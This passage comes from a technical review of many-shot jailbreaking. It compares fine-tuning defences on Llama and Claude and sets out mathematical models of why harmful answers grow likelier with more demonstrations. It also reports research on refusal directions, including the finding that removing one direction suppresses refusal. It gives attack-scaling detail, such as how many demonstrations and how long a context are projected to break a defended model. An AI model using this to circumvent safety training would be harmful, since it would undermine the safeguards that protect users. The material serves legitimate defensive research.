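Meta reported such a success a few months later with a similar method. The Llama team added examples to the supervised fine-tuning data in which safe answers follow unsafe demonstrations. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, this effectively neutralised even attacks with 256 demonstrations, with little or no effect on false refusals and most measures of helpfulness.

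The claim is stronger than the evidence published for it. Meta used an internal benchmark and acknowledges that outsiders cannot reproduce the numbers. The reported results are for the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, and give overall violation rates rather than showing how the rate changes with the number of demonstrations. The team had no set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests to place after a many-shot context, so it did not measure false refusals where this training would be most likely to cause them.

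The 8-billion-parameter version did worse in tests by outsiders. Ackerman and Panickssery, and separately Dai and Patel, jailbroke it with 48 harmful demonstrations. Its size may be part of the reason, since Meta's team found that an 8-billion-parameter model needs a larger proportion of safety data than a 70-billion-parameter model to become comparably safe.

### Fine-tuning Llama against the attack

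Ackerman and Panickssery gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further training of the same kind on a much smaller scale, with a single pass over about 4,000 examples. The attacks among them contained 8 to 49 demonstrations of harmful answers, or 8 to 65 insults, and always ended with an appropriate reply from the assistant. The training loss covered only that last reply, so the model was not trained to produce the harmful ones. Half of the attacks used the model's real role markers for the dialogue. The other half put the dialogue inside a single user message and used made-up speaker labels.

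The made-up labels correspond to a second defence, input sanitisation. The model's operator strips the special role markers from the user's text, so an attacker has to imitate them. This helps when users paste a transcript into a message, but it does nothing when the programming interface accepts invented assistant turns by design, because the software then adds the real markers itself.

The researchers included ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles as the remaining training examples, to preserve conversational ability and in-context learning. The table shows the share of responses that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate at the largest number of demonstrations (28 for the third set of questions and 48 for the others).

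| Test set | Real markers, before | Real markers, after | Made-up labels, before | Made-up labels, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, first set | 44% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Harmful questions, second set | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful questions, third set | 21% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Insults | 96% | 0% | 73% | 1% |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the jailbreak on all four sets, including two sets of harmful questions from sources that the training data did not use. Sanitisation alone was enough for the harmful questions but did not prevent most of the insults. The fine-tuned model failed too rarely for its responses to show whether adding sanitisation helps, but the likelihoods show a small extra benefit. At the largest number of demonstrations, the fine-tuned model assigned significantly lower likelihoods to the harmful answers with made-up labels than with real markers on every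 set except the first.

This study's slopes contradict Anthropic's. The next table compares the model before and after fine-tuning on attacks with made-up labels. Judging by the other reported values, the slope is the change in the logarithm of the negative log-likelihood for each doubling of the number of demonstrations. A negative slope means that harmful answers become more likely as the number of demonstrations increases.

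| Test set | Slope before | Slope after | Intercept before | Intercept after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, first set | −0.022 | −0.013 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Harmful questions, second set | −0.003 | +0.003 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Harmful questions, third set | −0.007 | +0.001 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.005 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Anil and colleagues found that training changed the intercept but not the slope. Here the slope changed on every set, while the intercept stayed the same on insults and even fell slightly on the third set. With the real markers, the slopes after fine-tuning were −0.011, +0.010, +0.002 and +0.001. Only the first set, which supplied the harmful questions for training, still had a clear downward trend. This is odd, since one would expect the training to work best on that set. The researchers projected that jailbreaks would return there at about 256 demonstrations.

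### Side effects of the fine-tuning

A model can resist attacks by refusing everything, so Ackerman and Panickssery also tested the fine-tuned model on 200 toxic requests and 200 harmless ones that look toxic. It refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests than before fine-tuning and at least as many of the toxic ones. The drop in refusals of harmless requests is slightly surprising, because the training consisted largely of refusals in suspicious-looking contexts.

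The test of in-context learning was a task in which the model has to work out from examples alone that it should label each digit in a string of ones and zeros as odd or even. Accuracy with 1 to 64 examples was essentially the same as before safety training. This result is less reassuring than it appears, because the training data included number-sequence puzzles specifically to protect this ability, and the test also uses sequences of digits. A translation or classification task would have been a harder test of whether the model still learns from examples in general.

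On a standard conversation benchmark, the average score fell from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, a difference well within the noise. In side-by-side comparisons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the fine-tuned model's refusals on the second set of questions, by 67% to 15%, because they were less curt and better fitted to the request. But in ordinary long conversations, it preferred the original model by 53% to 22%. The fine-tuned model had lost some of the explanatory style and tendency to use lists that Llama's earlier training had given it. The researchers expect that a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would fix this, which seems likely because the change is one of style.

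They also tried computing the loss on the fake assistant's harmful messages, hoping the model would learn to tell them apart from its own. This flattened the slopes very effectively, but they abandoned it because it amounts to training a model to produce harmful text, and they could not rule out that the model was learning to do so.

### Why the two studies disagree

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their success to the made-up labels in the training data. They report that without these labels, the model did not generalise beyond its training set. The labels may well have helped with unfamiliar attacks, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because the exponent in Anthropic's experiments stayed the same even on attacks of the kind used in training.

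The range of demonstrations used in training is a better candidate explanation, though it fits Anthropic's results poorly. Anthropic trained on at most ten demonstrations and tested on up to 30, whereas the attacks in Llama's training covered nearly the whole test range. A model might learn to ignore harmful demonstrations only at lengths it has seen. If so, Anthropic's curves should have become flat up to ten demonstrations and started falling after that, but Anil and colleagues describe a curve that shifted as a whole.

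The loss probably does not explain the difference in results, since both supervised experiments trained the model to give a safe final answer. The amount of training does not explain it either. Even if each of the 4,000 Llama examples had filled an 8,192-token window, they would have totalled 33 million tokens, about a thirtieth of Anthropic's longest run.

Anthropic summed the negative log-likelihood over all the tokens of an answer, while the Llama study averaged it per token. This difference probably does not matter, because dividing by the length of the answer lowers the line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope, if the answers are of similar length.

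A straight line on logarithmic axes can also flatten without any change in the power law's exponent. Suppose that added demonstrations reduce the negative log-likelihood from 2 to 1.5, and that training then adds 1 to both values. The fall is still 0.5, but the ratio between the values rises from 0.75 to 0.83, so the line is less steep. Training would have raised the additive constant K without changing the exponent. Ackerman and Panickssery fitted straight lines, so they cannot distinguish a higher K from a smaller exponent.

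This might account for the flatter slope on the first set of questions. It cannot account for the positive slopes on the second set and the insults, where longer attacks made harmful answers less likely, because a falling curve plus a constant still falls. Either change would also help a defender. Anil and colleagues had hoped for a higher K or a smaller exponent but found neither.

The remaining possible explanation is the difference between the models. Claude 2.0 was much larger than Llama-3.1-8B, and larger models tended to have larger exponents in Anthropic's tests, so training had a steeper slope to remove. Meta had probably also trained Llama against many-shot attacks before the extra fine-tuning. The 4,000 examples may have extended this partial defence, and they could do less for a model without one.

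The two studies also support different conclusions about behaviour. Anthropic's team reported negative log-likelihoods for its trained models. These can keep falling while a model continues to refuse, as happened in Llama with made-up labels, so the trained Claude models may also have refused almost everything at 30 demonstrations. The studies disagree about what would happen in much longer contexts, which the Llama study did not test.

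Ackerman and Panickssery give Llama 3.1's context window as 8,192 tokens and list this as a limitation. But *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the window as 128,000 tokens, and 8,000 only for the first phase of pretraining. Jailbreaks are projected to return at about 32,000 tokens, well within the model's limit, so anyone with enough computing power could test the projection.

A more decisive experiment would start from one public checkpoint, such as OLMo after supervised fine-tuning, and train several copies on the same attacks. The copies would differ in the maximum number of demonstrations used in training (ten or a hundred) and in the training objective (imitation or DPO). Testing them all with several hundred demonstrations, on both likelihoods and actual responses, would show whether the number of training demonstrations or the objective determines if the slope changes. It would also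 supply the control that the OLMo comparison lacks.

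## Mathematical explanations

Researchers have proposed three kinds of mathematical model to explain why harmful answers become more likely as demonstrations accumulate. The first treats demonstrations as evidence about the kind of assistant the language model is imitating. In the second, an attention head averages the demonstrations, and the average gets more accurate as their number grows. The third treats each demonstration as a small training step taken while the language model reads the prompt. All three can produce a rise in harmful answers, so the useful tests compare their predictions about the exact shape of that rise and about the effects of benign demonstrations, demonstration order and safety training.

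### Demonstrations as evidence

In 2022, Xie and others proposed that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference. They trained small models on text from a mixture of random processes. To predict the next symbol well, a model must infer which process is producing the text, and examples in the prompt help it do so.

For jailbreaking, suppose that a transcript comes either from an assistant that answers harmful requests (H) or from a safe one that refuses them (S). Bayes' rule gives the odds of H after n demonstrations:

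odds(H | d₁, …, dₙ) = odds(H) · r₁ · r₂ · … · rₙ, where rᵢ = P(dᵢ | H) / P(dᵢ | S)

The prior odds, odds(H), are the model's odds on H before it reads any demonstrations. The likelihood ratio rᵢ compares how probable demonstration i is under H and under S. The formula assumes that the assistant's behaviour stays the same throughout the transcript and that the demonstrations are otherwise independent.

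Suppose that safety training has lowered the prior odds of H to one in a million. If each harmful demonstration is twice as probable under H as under S, 20 of them multiply the odds by 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million, which makes H and S about equally likely. At a ratio of 1.1, the same change takes about 145 demonstrations. Lowering the prior odds by another factor of a thousand would add only 10 demonstrations at a ratio of 2 and 72 at a ratio of 1.1. At a ratio of 2, the probability of H also rises fairly abruptly, from 1% at about 13 demonstrations to 99% at about 27.

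Zhang and colleagues connect this probability to the attack's success rate:

P(harmful output) = p_S + (p_H − p_S) · P(H | context)

Here p_H and p_S are the probabilities of a harmful output under behaviours H and S. The success rate can level off below 100%, because even a model that assigns probability 1 to H produces harmful output only with probability p_H.

Zhang and colleagues checked the assumption of two behaviours by examining the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B while it responded to different contexts. Two clusters described these states better than one, three or four did, by a standard criterion that penalises extra clusters. This is weak support, because a mixture of refusals and compliant answers could form two clusters whether or not the model does anything like Bayesian updating.

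### Likelihood ratios of benign demonstrations

A benign demonstration has a likelihood ratio too, and small departures from 1 add up.

| Ratio per benign demonstration | Odds multiplied by, with 32 of them | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 4.8 | amplification |
| 1 | 1 | none |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | dilution |

The ratio could exceed 1 if the safe assistant is overcautious. If it refuses 5% of harmless requests while H answers them all, each harmless answer is about 1.05 times as probable under H. The ratio would fall below 1 if unscrupulous assistants rarely appear in transcripts full of ordinary questions. Dai and Patel estimate that 32 benign demonstrations multiply Llama's odds of compliance by 0.54, which corresponds to a ratio of about 0.98 per demonstration.

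The Bayesian account can therefore fit dilution, amplification or no effect, so none of these results tests it. Zhang and colleagues' version is easier to test because it always treats benign demonstrations as evidence for S. It cannot explain the amplification that Dai and Patel found in OLMo after supervised fine-tuning.

Their formula also makes a prediction about mixed contexts. If each harmful demonstration adds e_h to the log-odds and each benign one subtracts e_b, the total evidence from k demonstrations with a harmful share s is

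k · (s·e_h − (1 − s)·e_b)

This is positive only if s is greater than e_b/(e_h + e_b). With e_h = 0.7 and e_b = 0.1, the threshold is 12.5%. Lengthening a context without changing its mix should help the attacker when s is above the threshold and hurt the attacker when s is below it.

Zhang and colleagues explain the advantage of varied topics with a penalty for each pair of similar harmful demonstrations. This explanation cannot hold for long contexts, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of demonstrations. If each demonstration adds 0.7 to the evidence and each pair subtracts 0.01, the total peaks at about 70 demonstrations and then declines. The problem hardly matters for their tests, which used at most 12 demonstrations.

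### Why the observed curve is slower

Exact Bayesian updating makes the odds of H over S grow exponentially with n, which is too fast to produce a power law. Once H is much more likely than S, the negative log-likelihood of a short harmful answer such as "yes" is roughly 1 divided by the odds. With prior odds of one in a million and a likelihood ratio of 2 per demonstration, going from 40 to 80 demonstrations would reduce the negative log-likelihood by a factor of about a trillion. A power law with an exponent of 0.5 would reduce it by 29%.

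One solution is to let later demonstrations count for less, as in the formula of Bigelow and colleagues:

log odds(H | n demonstrations) = log odds(H) + γ·n^(1−α)

The derivation assumes that the negative log-likelihood of the nth demonstration follows a power law, A·n^(−α). Summing the first n terms gives approximately A/(1 − α) · n^(1−α). When α = 0, the formula gives exact updating, and γ is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

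The slower growth is thus an assumption chosen to match earlier data and does not follow from Bayes' rule. The derivation is also inconsistent, because it starts from a power law for the negative log-likelihood but ends with a formula that makes the negative log-likelihood fall faster than any power law.

To get a true power law, the evidence has to grow with the logarithm of n, as Dai and Patel assumed in their regression. If n demonstrations add a·log n to the log-odds, they multiply the odds by nᵃ. Once H is much more likely than S,

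NLL ≈ n^(−a) / odds(H)

The exponent is a, and the prior affects only the starting level. Safety training that lowers the prior would therefore raise the intercept without changing the exponent, as Anil and colleagues found.

The next table compares the three growth rates using invented constants. The middle columns show how many demonstrations make H and S equally likely.

| Evidence from n demonstrations | Prior odds of one in a million | Prior odds of one in a billion | Eventual fall in NLL |
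|---|---|---|---|
| n·log 2 | 20 | 30 | exponential in n |
| √n·log 2 | 397 | 894 | exponential in √n |
| 3·log n | 100 | 1,000 | power law, exponent 3 |

How fast the evidence grows affects how much a defender gains by lowering the prior odds. If the defender lowers them by a factor of a thousand, the attacker needs 10 more demonstrations under exact updating, but 900 more when the evidence grows logarithmically.

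Bigelow and colleagues also predicted the number of demonstrations at which each model would become more likely than not to give the harmful answer. Their predictions correlated with the observed numbers at 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-7B. However, they tested these predictions on held-out strengths of intervention on the model's activations, not on longer contexts, so the correlations do not show that a few demonstrations are enough to forecast the effect of many. The formula also describes averages over 100 prompts for yes/no personality questions, and single prompts with harmful requests may behave differently.

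Arora and colleagues keep exact updating but let each demonstration count as a fraction κ of a full update (they call this coefficient K). With one demonstrated behaviour and one alternative, the probability of the next demonstrated answer is

p(n) = [ρ₊·P₊^(κn+1) + ρ₋·P₋^(κn+1)] / [ρ₊·P₊^(κn) + ρ₋·P₋^(κn)]

The priors are ρ₊ for the demonstrated behaviour and ρ₋ for the alternative, and P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of a demonstrated answer under each. If ρ₊ is one in a million, P₊ is 0.8, P₋ is 0.4 and κ is 1, the overall probability of a demonstrated answer starts at 0.4, reaches 0.6 after 20 demonstrations and is almost 0.8 after 30. With κ = 0.25, it takes 80 and 120 demonstrations to reach the same values.

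The coefficient stretches the curve without changing its shape, so the probability still approaches its limit exponentially. Even so, the formula passed a check on artificial data. The five processes were equally common in training, and the fitted priors were roughly equal. But the formula fits the measured points only about as well as formulas with no Bayesian basis, so Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

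Averaging over requests could also turn exponential declines into a power law, as it can for repeated independent attempts. Suppose that for each request the negative log-likelihood falls exactly exponentially, as e^(−bn), and that the rates b follow a gamma distribution with shape α and mean α/n_c. The average over all requests is then

(1 + n/n_c)^(−α)

This is the bounded power law that Anil and colleagues fitted, apart from its constants C and K. A model could therefore update exactly on each request while the published averages followed a power law. Curves for single requests, each averaged over many draws of demonstrations, would show whether this happens.

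### A theorem about arbitrarily long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, used the same idea to prove that, under certain assumptions, no positive prior is low enough to protect a model. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

P = w·P₋ + (1 − w)·P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and w is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 (bad) to +1 (good). The theorem has three assumptions:

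- The weight w is greater than zero.
- After every possible prompt, the average score of the next sentence from P₋ is at most g, a negative number.
- In text sampled from P₋, each new sentence raises log(P₋/P₊) by more than d on average, however long the text already is.

Then for any ε greater than zero, there is a prompt of

(1/d) · (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences after which the model's average score is below g + ε. (The paper calls w, d and g α, β and γ.)

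The proof samples the prompt from P₋. After L sentences, the average of log(P₋/P₊) is greater than d·L, so at least one text s of that length must exceed d·L. By Bayes' rule, the weight of P₋ after this text is

1 / (1 + ((1 − w)/w) · P₊(s)/P₋(s))

With the number of sentences in the theorem, P₊(s)/P₋(s) falls below wε/4. The model's average score is then within ε of that of P₋.

If w is one in a million, d is log 2 and ε is 0.1, about 25 sentences are enough. For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/w) at 18 to 30 and d at 5 to 20, which gives between one and seven sentences. But these estimates are for traits such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration, so they are weak evidence about dangerous requests. Nobody knows how to extract a model's actual components, so the team approximated P₋ with a copy of Llama fine-tuned to show the trait.

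Wolf and colleagues extended the theorem to several defences. If the operator samples m responses and keeps the best-behaved one, the attacker needs only log(m)/d more sentences, or about seven when m = 100 and d = log 2. A protective instruction at the start of the context lengthens the prompt the attacker needs, roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. In a real conversation, the model's well-behaved replies also increase how much the attacker must write. A many-shot jailbreak avoids this because the attacker writes the model's replies.

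The theorem gives a prompt length that is sufficient under its assumptions, but that length may exceed a deployed model's context window. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues let the evidence from each sentence shrink as the prompt gets longer, so that the total grows as L^(1−η), with η less than 1. A successful prompt still exists, but if the total evidence is L^0.2·log 2, reaching the target in the example above takes about 10 million sentences, far more than a window of 1 million tokens can hold. If the total evidence has a finite limit, the proof no longer works.

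The theorem also needs stronger assumptions than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract says that a prompt can trigger any behaviour that the model has a finite probability of showing. But a model might give a harmful answer to one request in a thousand, regardless of what came before. Its probability of giving n harmful answers in a row would be 1000^(−n), which tends to zero much faster than it could if the model had a persistently harmful component with a fixed weight. The theorem does not apply to this model, and no prompt makes it behave worse. By assuming a persistently harmful component, Wolf and colleagues assume that a long run of bad answers makes another one more likely. This is plausible for a model trained on human text, in which people tend to stay in character, but further training might change it.

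Wolf and colleagues also suggest that safety training might make an attack easier in one respect. They estimated d at about five times as high in the chat version of Llama 2 as in the base version, perhaps because bad behaviour is easier to distinguish from good behaviour after training. If training lowered w from one in a hundred to one in a million but raised d from 1 to 5, the length needed for even odds would fall from about 4.6 sentences to 2.8. They leave this as a conjecture, and the results of Anil and colleagues do not support it, since ordinary safety training left the exponent roughly unchanged.

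### An attention head that averages

Anil and colleagues derived power laws from a simplified transformer without using Bayes' rule. In their model, a single attention head carries all the information from the demonstrations to the final question. It gives every demonstration the same attention score, a₁, and gives the token that marks the start of the text a score of a₀. Attention converts these scores into weights that add up to 1. With n demonstrations and c = e^(a₀−a₁), the start token gets a weight of c/(n + c) and each demonstration gets 1/(n + c).

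Each demonstration contributes a vector vᵢ, and the start token contributes v₀. The head's output is

hₙ = (c/(n + c))·v₀ + (n/(n + c))·v̄ₙ

where v̄ₙ is the average of v₁ to vₙ. As n grows, the average approaches a limit v, and so does the output. The remaining distance is

hₙ − v = (c/(n + c))·(v₀ − v) + (n/(n + c))·(v̄ₙ − v)

If all the demonstrations are identical, v̄ₙ equals v and the second term is zero. The distance then falls approximately as 1/n, an exponent of 1, once n is much larger than c. With c = 10, for example, the start token has half the weight after 10 demonstrations, 9% after 100 and 1% after 1,000.

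When demonstrations vary, each vector has a part shared with the others and an individual part. For pairs such as "grass: green" and "blood: red", the shared part might represent the task of naming a colour, and the individual part the particular colour. Averaging the vectors partly cancels out the individual parts. By the central limit theorem, what remains of them typically shrinks as 1/√n. This is slower than 1/n, so it dominates and gives an exponent of 1/2.

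Anil and colleagues then treat the rest of the model as a smooth function f that turns the head's output into a probability of success. For a small distance,

f(hₙ) ≈ f(v) + ∇f·(hₙ − v)

The probability therefore approaches its limit f(v) at the same rate as the output approaches v. If f(v) is above zero, the negative log-likelihood also follows a power law, with a floor K = −log f(v).

In the toy model, the exponent of 1/2 describes how far a single prompt typically is from the limit, but Anil and colleagues measured an average over many draws of demonstrations. The random deviations v̄ₙ − v average to zero, so in the first-order formula they drop out of the average and leave the 1/n term from the start token. The next term of the expansion depends on the square of the deviations and is also of order 1/n. The toy model therefore predicts an exponent of 1 for the average, even when the demonstrations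 vary.

The measurements cover too narrow a range to separate the exponent from the floor, so it is difficult to compare either exponent with the data. For example, an exponent of 1/2 fits a fall in negative log-likelihood from 560 to 400 between 1 and 64 demonstrations if the floor is about 377. The derivation also leaves out model size, so the larger exponents in larger models are a problem for it unless they only reflect lower floors. Anil and colleagues left tests of the mechanism to future work.

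### Demonstrations as training steps

The third explanation compares reading demonstrations with fine-tuning on them. It starts from an exact identity, which Chen and colleagues take from earlier work, probably that of Dherin and others (2025). Suppose that an attention layer produces the vector A(x) for the request x alone and A(C, x) when a context C comes first. The next layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W. The effect of the context is the same as that of changing the matrix:

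W·A(C, x) = (W + ΔW)·A(x), where ΔW = W·(A(C, x) − A(x))·A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Multiplying ΔW by A(x) confirms this, since A(x)ᵀA(x) cancels the denominator. ΔW is a column vector times a row vector, as is a gradient step on a single example in such a layer. Chen and colleagues apply the identity one token at a time, so a long context becomes a series of small weight changes.

The identity holds for any context, including meaningless filler, and contains no training objective. ΔW also depends on x, so a different request would need a different ΔW, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all requests. The identity alone therefore does not show that harmful demonstrations act like training on harmful answers.

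Chen and colleagues try to supply it with a first-order expansion. Let Z(x; θ) be the model's internal activation for the request x with weights θ. A fine-tuning step on N harmful examples with losses L₁, …, L_N changes the activation by approximately

ΔZ ≈ −(η/N) · Σ ∇Z(x; θ)·∇Lᵢ

where η is the step size. This is a standard result about actual fine-tuning with a small step. But Chen and colleagues define the activation after the demonstrations as the activation after such a step, and then expand it. The definition assumes the equivalence they set out to prove. The argument supports an analogy at most, although they go on to call the two states "structurally isomorphic". Elsewhere in the paper they describe the updates more cautiously as "fine-tuning-like".

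As written, the formula also does not explain why longer attacks work better. It divides by N, so adding similar examples improves the estimate of the average gradient but does not lengthen the step. If each example instead contributes a step of fixed size, the total step grows with N, and the first-order approximation becomes less accurate at large N, where the attack is strongest.

A toy model with one parameter shows how large the first-order formula's error can be. Let z be the log-odds of a harmful answer, starting at −13.8 (one in a million). Gradient descent on one harmful example raises z by η·(1 − p), where p is the current probability of the harmful answer. With η = log 2, it takes just over 20 examples to reach even odds, much as in the Bayesian example. After 200 examples, z is about 4.8 under gradient descent, because the steps shrink as p approaches 1, but about 125 under the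 first-order formula, which keeps using the initial slope. Under gradient descent, doubling the number of examples to 400 roughly halves the negative log-likelihood, as in a power law with an exponent close to 1. Gradient descent can thus produce the observed kind of curve, whereas the first-order formula makes the negative log-likelihood fall exponentially, the same problem that exact Bayesian updating has.

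Chen and colleagues also use the analogy to explain their defence, in which a single refusal after the request counters many harmful demonstrations. In their account, the refusal adds a corrective shift to the harmful shift in the activation at the request. In the usual left-to-right transformer, however, text after the request cannot change that activation, only those at later positions, including the one where the reply begins. The researchers suggest that one refusal outweighs many harmful examples because it produces a much larger gradient, but their derivation does not show this.

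### Order, benign demonstrations and safety training

The simplest versions of the three models compare as follows.

| | Bayesian, independent demonstrations | Averaging head | First-order gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of order | none | none | none |
| Benign demonstrations | raise or lower the odds, depending on their ratio | pull the output towards the benign average | depends on the direction of their gradients |
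| Ordinary safety training | lowers the prior | can lower the limit f(v), but not the exponent | no specific prediction |
| Very long attack | succeeds if the ratio stays above 1 | can level off at a low success rate | outside the valid range |

Benign demonstrations could help distinguish the Bayesian model from the averaging one. In a long context, an averaging head's output depends on the proportion of harmful demonstrations, so doubling both the harmful and benign ones should have little effect. In the Bayesian model, this doubles the evidence for whichever behaviour the demonstrations favour. In the averaging model, the same benign demonstrations can also raise compliance when there are few harmful ones and lower it when there are many.

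None of the simple versions predicts the recency bias that Dai and Patel observed, because products, averages and sums do not depend on order. Each can be changed to allow it. A Bayesian model could allow the assistant's behaviour to switch partway through the transcript, which would make recent evidence more relevant. An attention head could give later demonstrations higher scores. Gradient descent already favours recent examples if it takes the steps one after another. In the one-parameter model, starting from even odds, 32 compliant answers followed by 32 refusals leave the probability of a harmful answer at about 6%, and the reverse order leaves it at about 94%.

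The harder problem is to explain recency without losing the effect of many distant demonstrations. If harmful behaviour has a 1% chance of ending after each turn, a Bayesian model can assign at most a 99% probability to its continuing, however many demonstrations the prompt contains. If the weights in an averaging head halve every four places, even an endless series of demonstrations reduces noise only as much as about 12 equally weighted ones.

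A slower decline avoids this limit. Suppose a harmful demonstration j places before the request adds a/j to the log-odds. The total from n demonstrations is then approximately a·log n plus a constant, which produces a power law. For Dai and Patel's arrangements of 32 harmful and 32 benign demonstrations, the harmful ones would have 86% of the total weight when they come last, about 50% in random order, 43% when they alternate, 23% in the middle and 14% when they come first. This is close to the observed ranking, though the middle and first positions gave nearly equal results. The a/j rule fits Chen and colleagues' refusal experiment less well, because moving the refusal from the start to the middle should roughly double its effect on the log-odds, but the effect nearly quadrupled.

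Safety training on examples of the attack can be interpreted in Bayesian terms. If the training data often contain harmful dialogues followed by a safe answer, such dialogues are no longer good evidence that the assistant will comply. Their likelihood ratio should move towards 1 or below it. If it falls below 1, longer attacks would make harmful answers less likely. This matches the flatter and sometimes reversed slopes that Ackerman and Panickssery found after fine-tuning Llama. But Anil and colleagues also trained a model to give safe answers after harmful demonstrations, and the exponent barely changed.

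## Measurements inside the models

The mathematical models do not explain what changes inside a language model as the number of demonstrations grows. The language model may stop recognising that the target request is harmful. It may still recognise the harm but no longer refuse, or it may adopt the persona of an assistant that does not refuse. All three would lead to the same harmful answer, so researchers need to examine the model's internal computation to tell them apart.

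### Activations and directions

A transformer processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers, which researchers treat as the coordinates of a point in 4,096-dimensional space. A direction in that space is another list of 4,096 numbers, scaled so that their squares sum to 1. The component of an activation h along a direction d is h·d, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. In two dimensions, the activation (3, 4) has a component of 3 along (1, 0) and of 5 along (0.6, 0.8).

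To find a direction, researchers usually run the model on two sets of prompts and subtract the average activations:

d ∝ mean(h | harmful prompts) − mean(h | harmless prompts)

This direction separates the two sets, but it may reflect any difference between them, including length or vocabulary. It may also have no influence on the answer. To test for influence, researchers change the component along the direction, leave everything else alone and observe whether the answer changes. They also need a control, such as an equally large change along a random direction, because any sufficiently large disturbance can alter a model's output.

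### Drift as demonstrations accumulate

Chen and colleagues measured activations in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B during the many-shot attack itself. They first ran each model on a balanced set of harmful and benign prompts without demonstrations, then used principal component analysis to find the plane in which the activations varied most. They then put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before one fixed harmful request and plotted the final token's activation on that plane.

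In both models, the points moved towards the benign prompts as the number of demonstrations grew. With one demonstration they lay among the harmful prompts, and with 16 they formed a separate cluster entirely on the benign side. The clusters for 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations lay in between, in that order.

Chen and colleagues fixed the plane before adding any demonstrations, so the drift is not an artefact of choosing axes that display it. But the plane keeps only two of Llama's 4,096 dimensions and does not show movement in the others. Two points that nearly coincide on the plane can be far apart in the full space, so even when an attacked request lands among benign prompts, the rest of the model may process it differently from them.

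The plane was also derived from isolated prompts, whereas the attack is a long conversation. Adding 16 dialogues changes the length, format and subject matter of the input, any of which could move the activation. A comparison with 16 benign demonstrations would be especially informative, because Dai and Patel found that these usually make Llama comply less. If benign demonstrations also moved the activation towards the benign side, the drift could not be what causes compliance.

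Chen and colleagues interpret the drift as the sum of small, consistent displacements, one per demonstration, and liken it to fine-tuning on harmful answers. If every demonstration added the same displacement, the step from 8 to 16 demonstrations would be eight times as long as the step from 1 to 2. The order of the clusters does not test this, because an attention head that averages the demonstrations would produce the same order, and a Bayesian model could too. With c = 10, the demonstrations' share of the head's attention weight would be 9%, 17%, 29%, 44% and 62% for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 demonstrations.

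A stronger correlational test would check, across many requests, whether the model is more likely to answer those that drift furthest. More than a third of the 32-demonstration attacks on HarmBench requests still failed against Llama, which leaves enough refusals to compare.

### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had earlier linked refusal to a single direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and at each formatting token between the request and the reply. They then kept the direction with the greatest effect on refusal in a separate validation set.

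Removing the component made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, which is evidence that the component plays a causal role in refusal. With the component added, for example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

These tests show that the direction can control refusal, but not that it is the only one that can. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and others found in 2025 that families of directions can do so. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe, incomplete and impossible requests. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right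 angle. Some of that similarity comes from the method, which used the same harmless prompts as the baseline for most of the directions.

Yet adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect on how often the models refused. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for unsafe requests, the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the incomplete, unsupported and similar requests. Refusal therefore has several components, although many of them lead to the same behaviour.

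Jailbreaks can weaken these components without eliminating them. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a model trained to have several refusal directions, prompt-based jailbreaks reduced five of them by 10% to 58%. A many-shot attack might also weaken them in this way, but Chen and colleagues' plot cannot show whether it does, because its axes may mix refusal with the recognition of harm.

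### Recognising harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, found that activations group by harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and by whether the model will refuse a few tokens later. At the last token of the instruction, harmful requests that the model accepted had activations close to those of harmful requests it refused. At the last formatting token before the reply, the accepted harmful requests were instead close to accepted harmless ones. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

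This makes Chen and colleagues' result ambiguous. They used the final token of the context and request. If that was a formatting token, the drift may only show that the model was becoming less likely to refuse, which is already clear from its answers. If it was the last token of the request itself, the drift would be better evidence that the model was becoming less able to recognise harm.

To test the difference causally, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request could cause harm, and told them to answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger refusals, because "Certainly" expresses agreement. The second is weaker evidence, because "No" is also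 a typical way to refuse. Adding the refusal direction produced "No" for harmful requests too, so it may favour that word whether or not the model has recognised harm.

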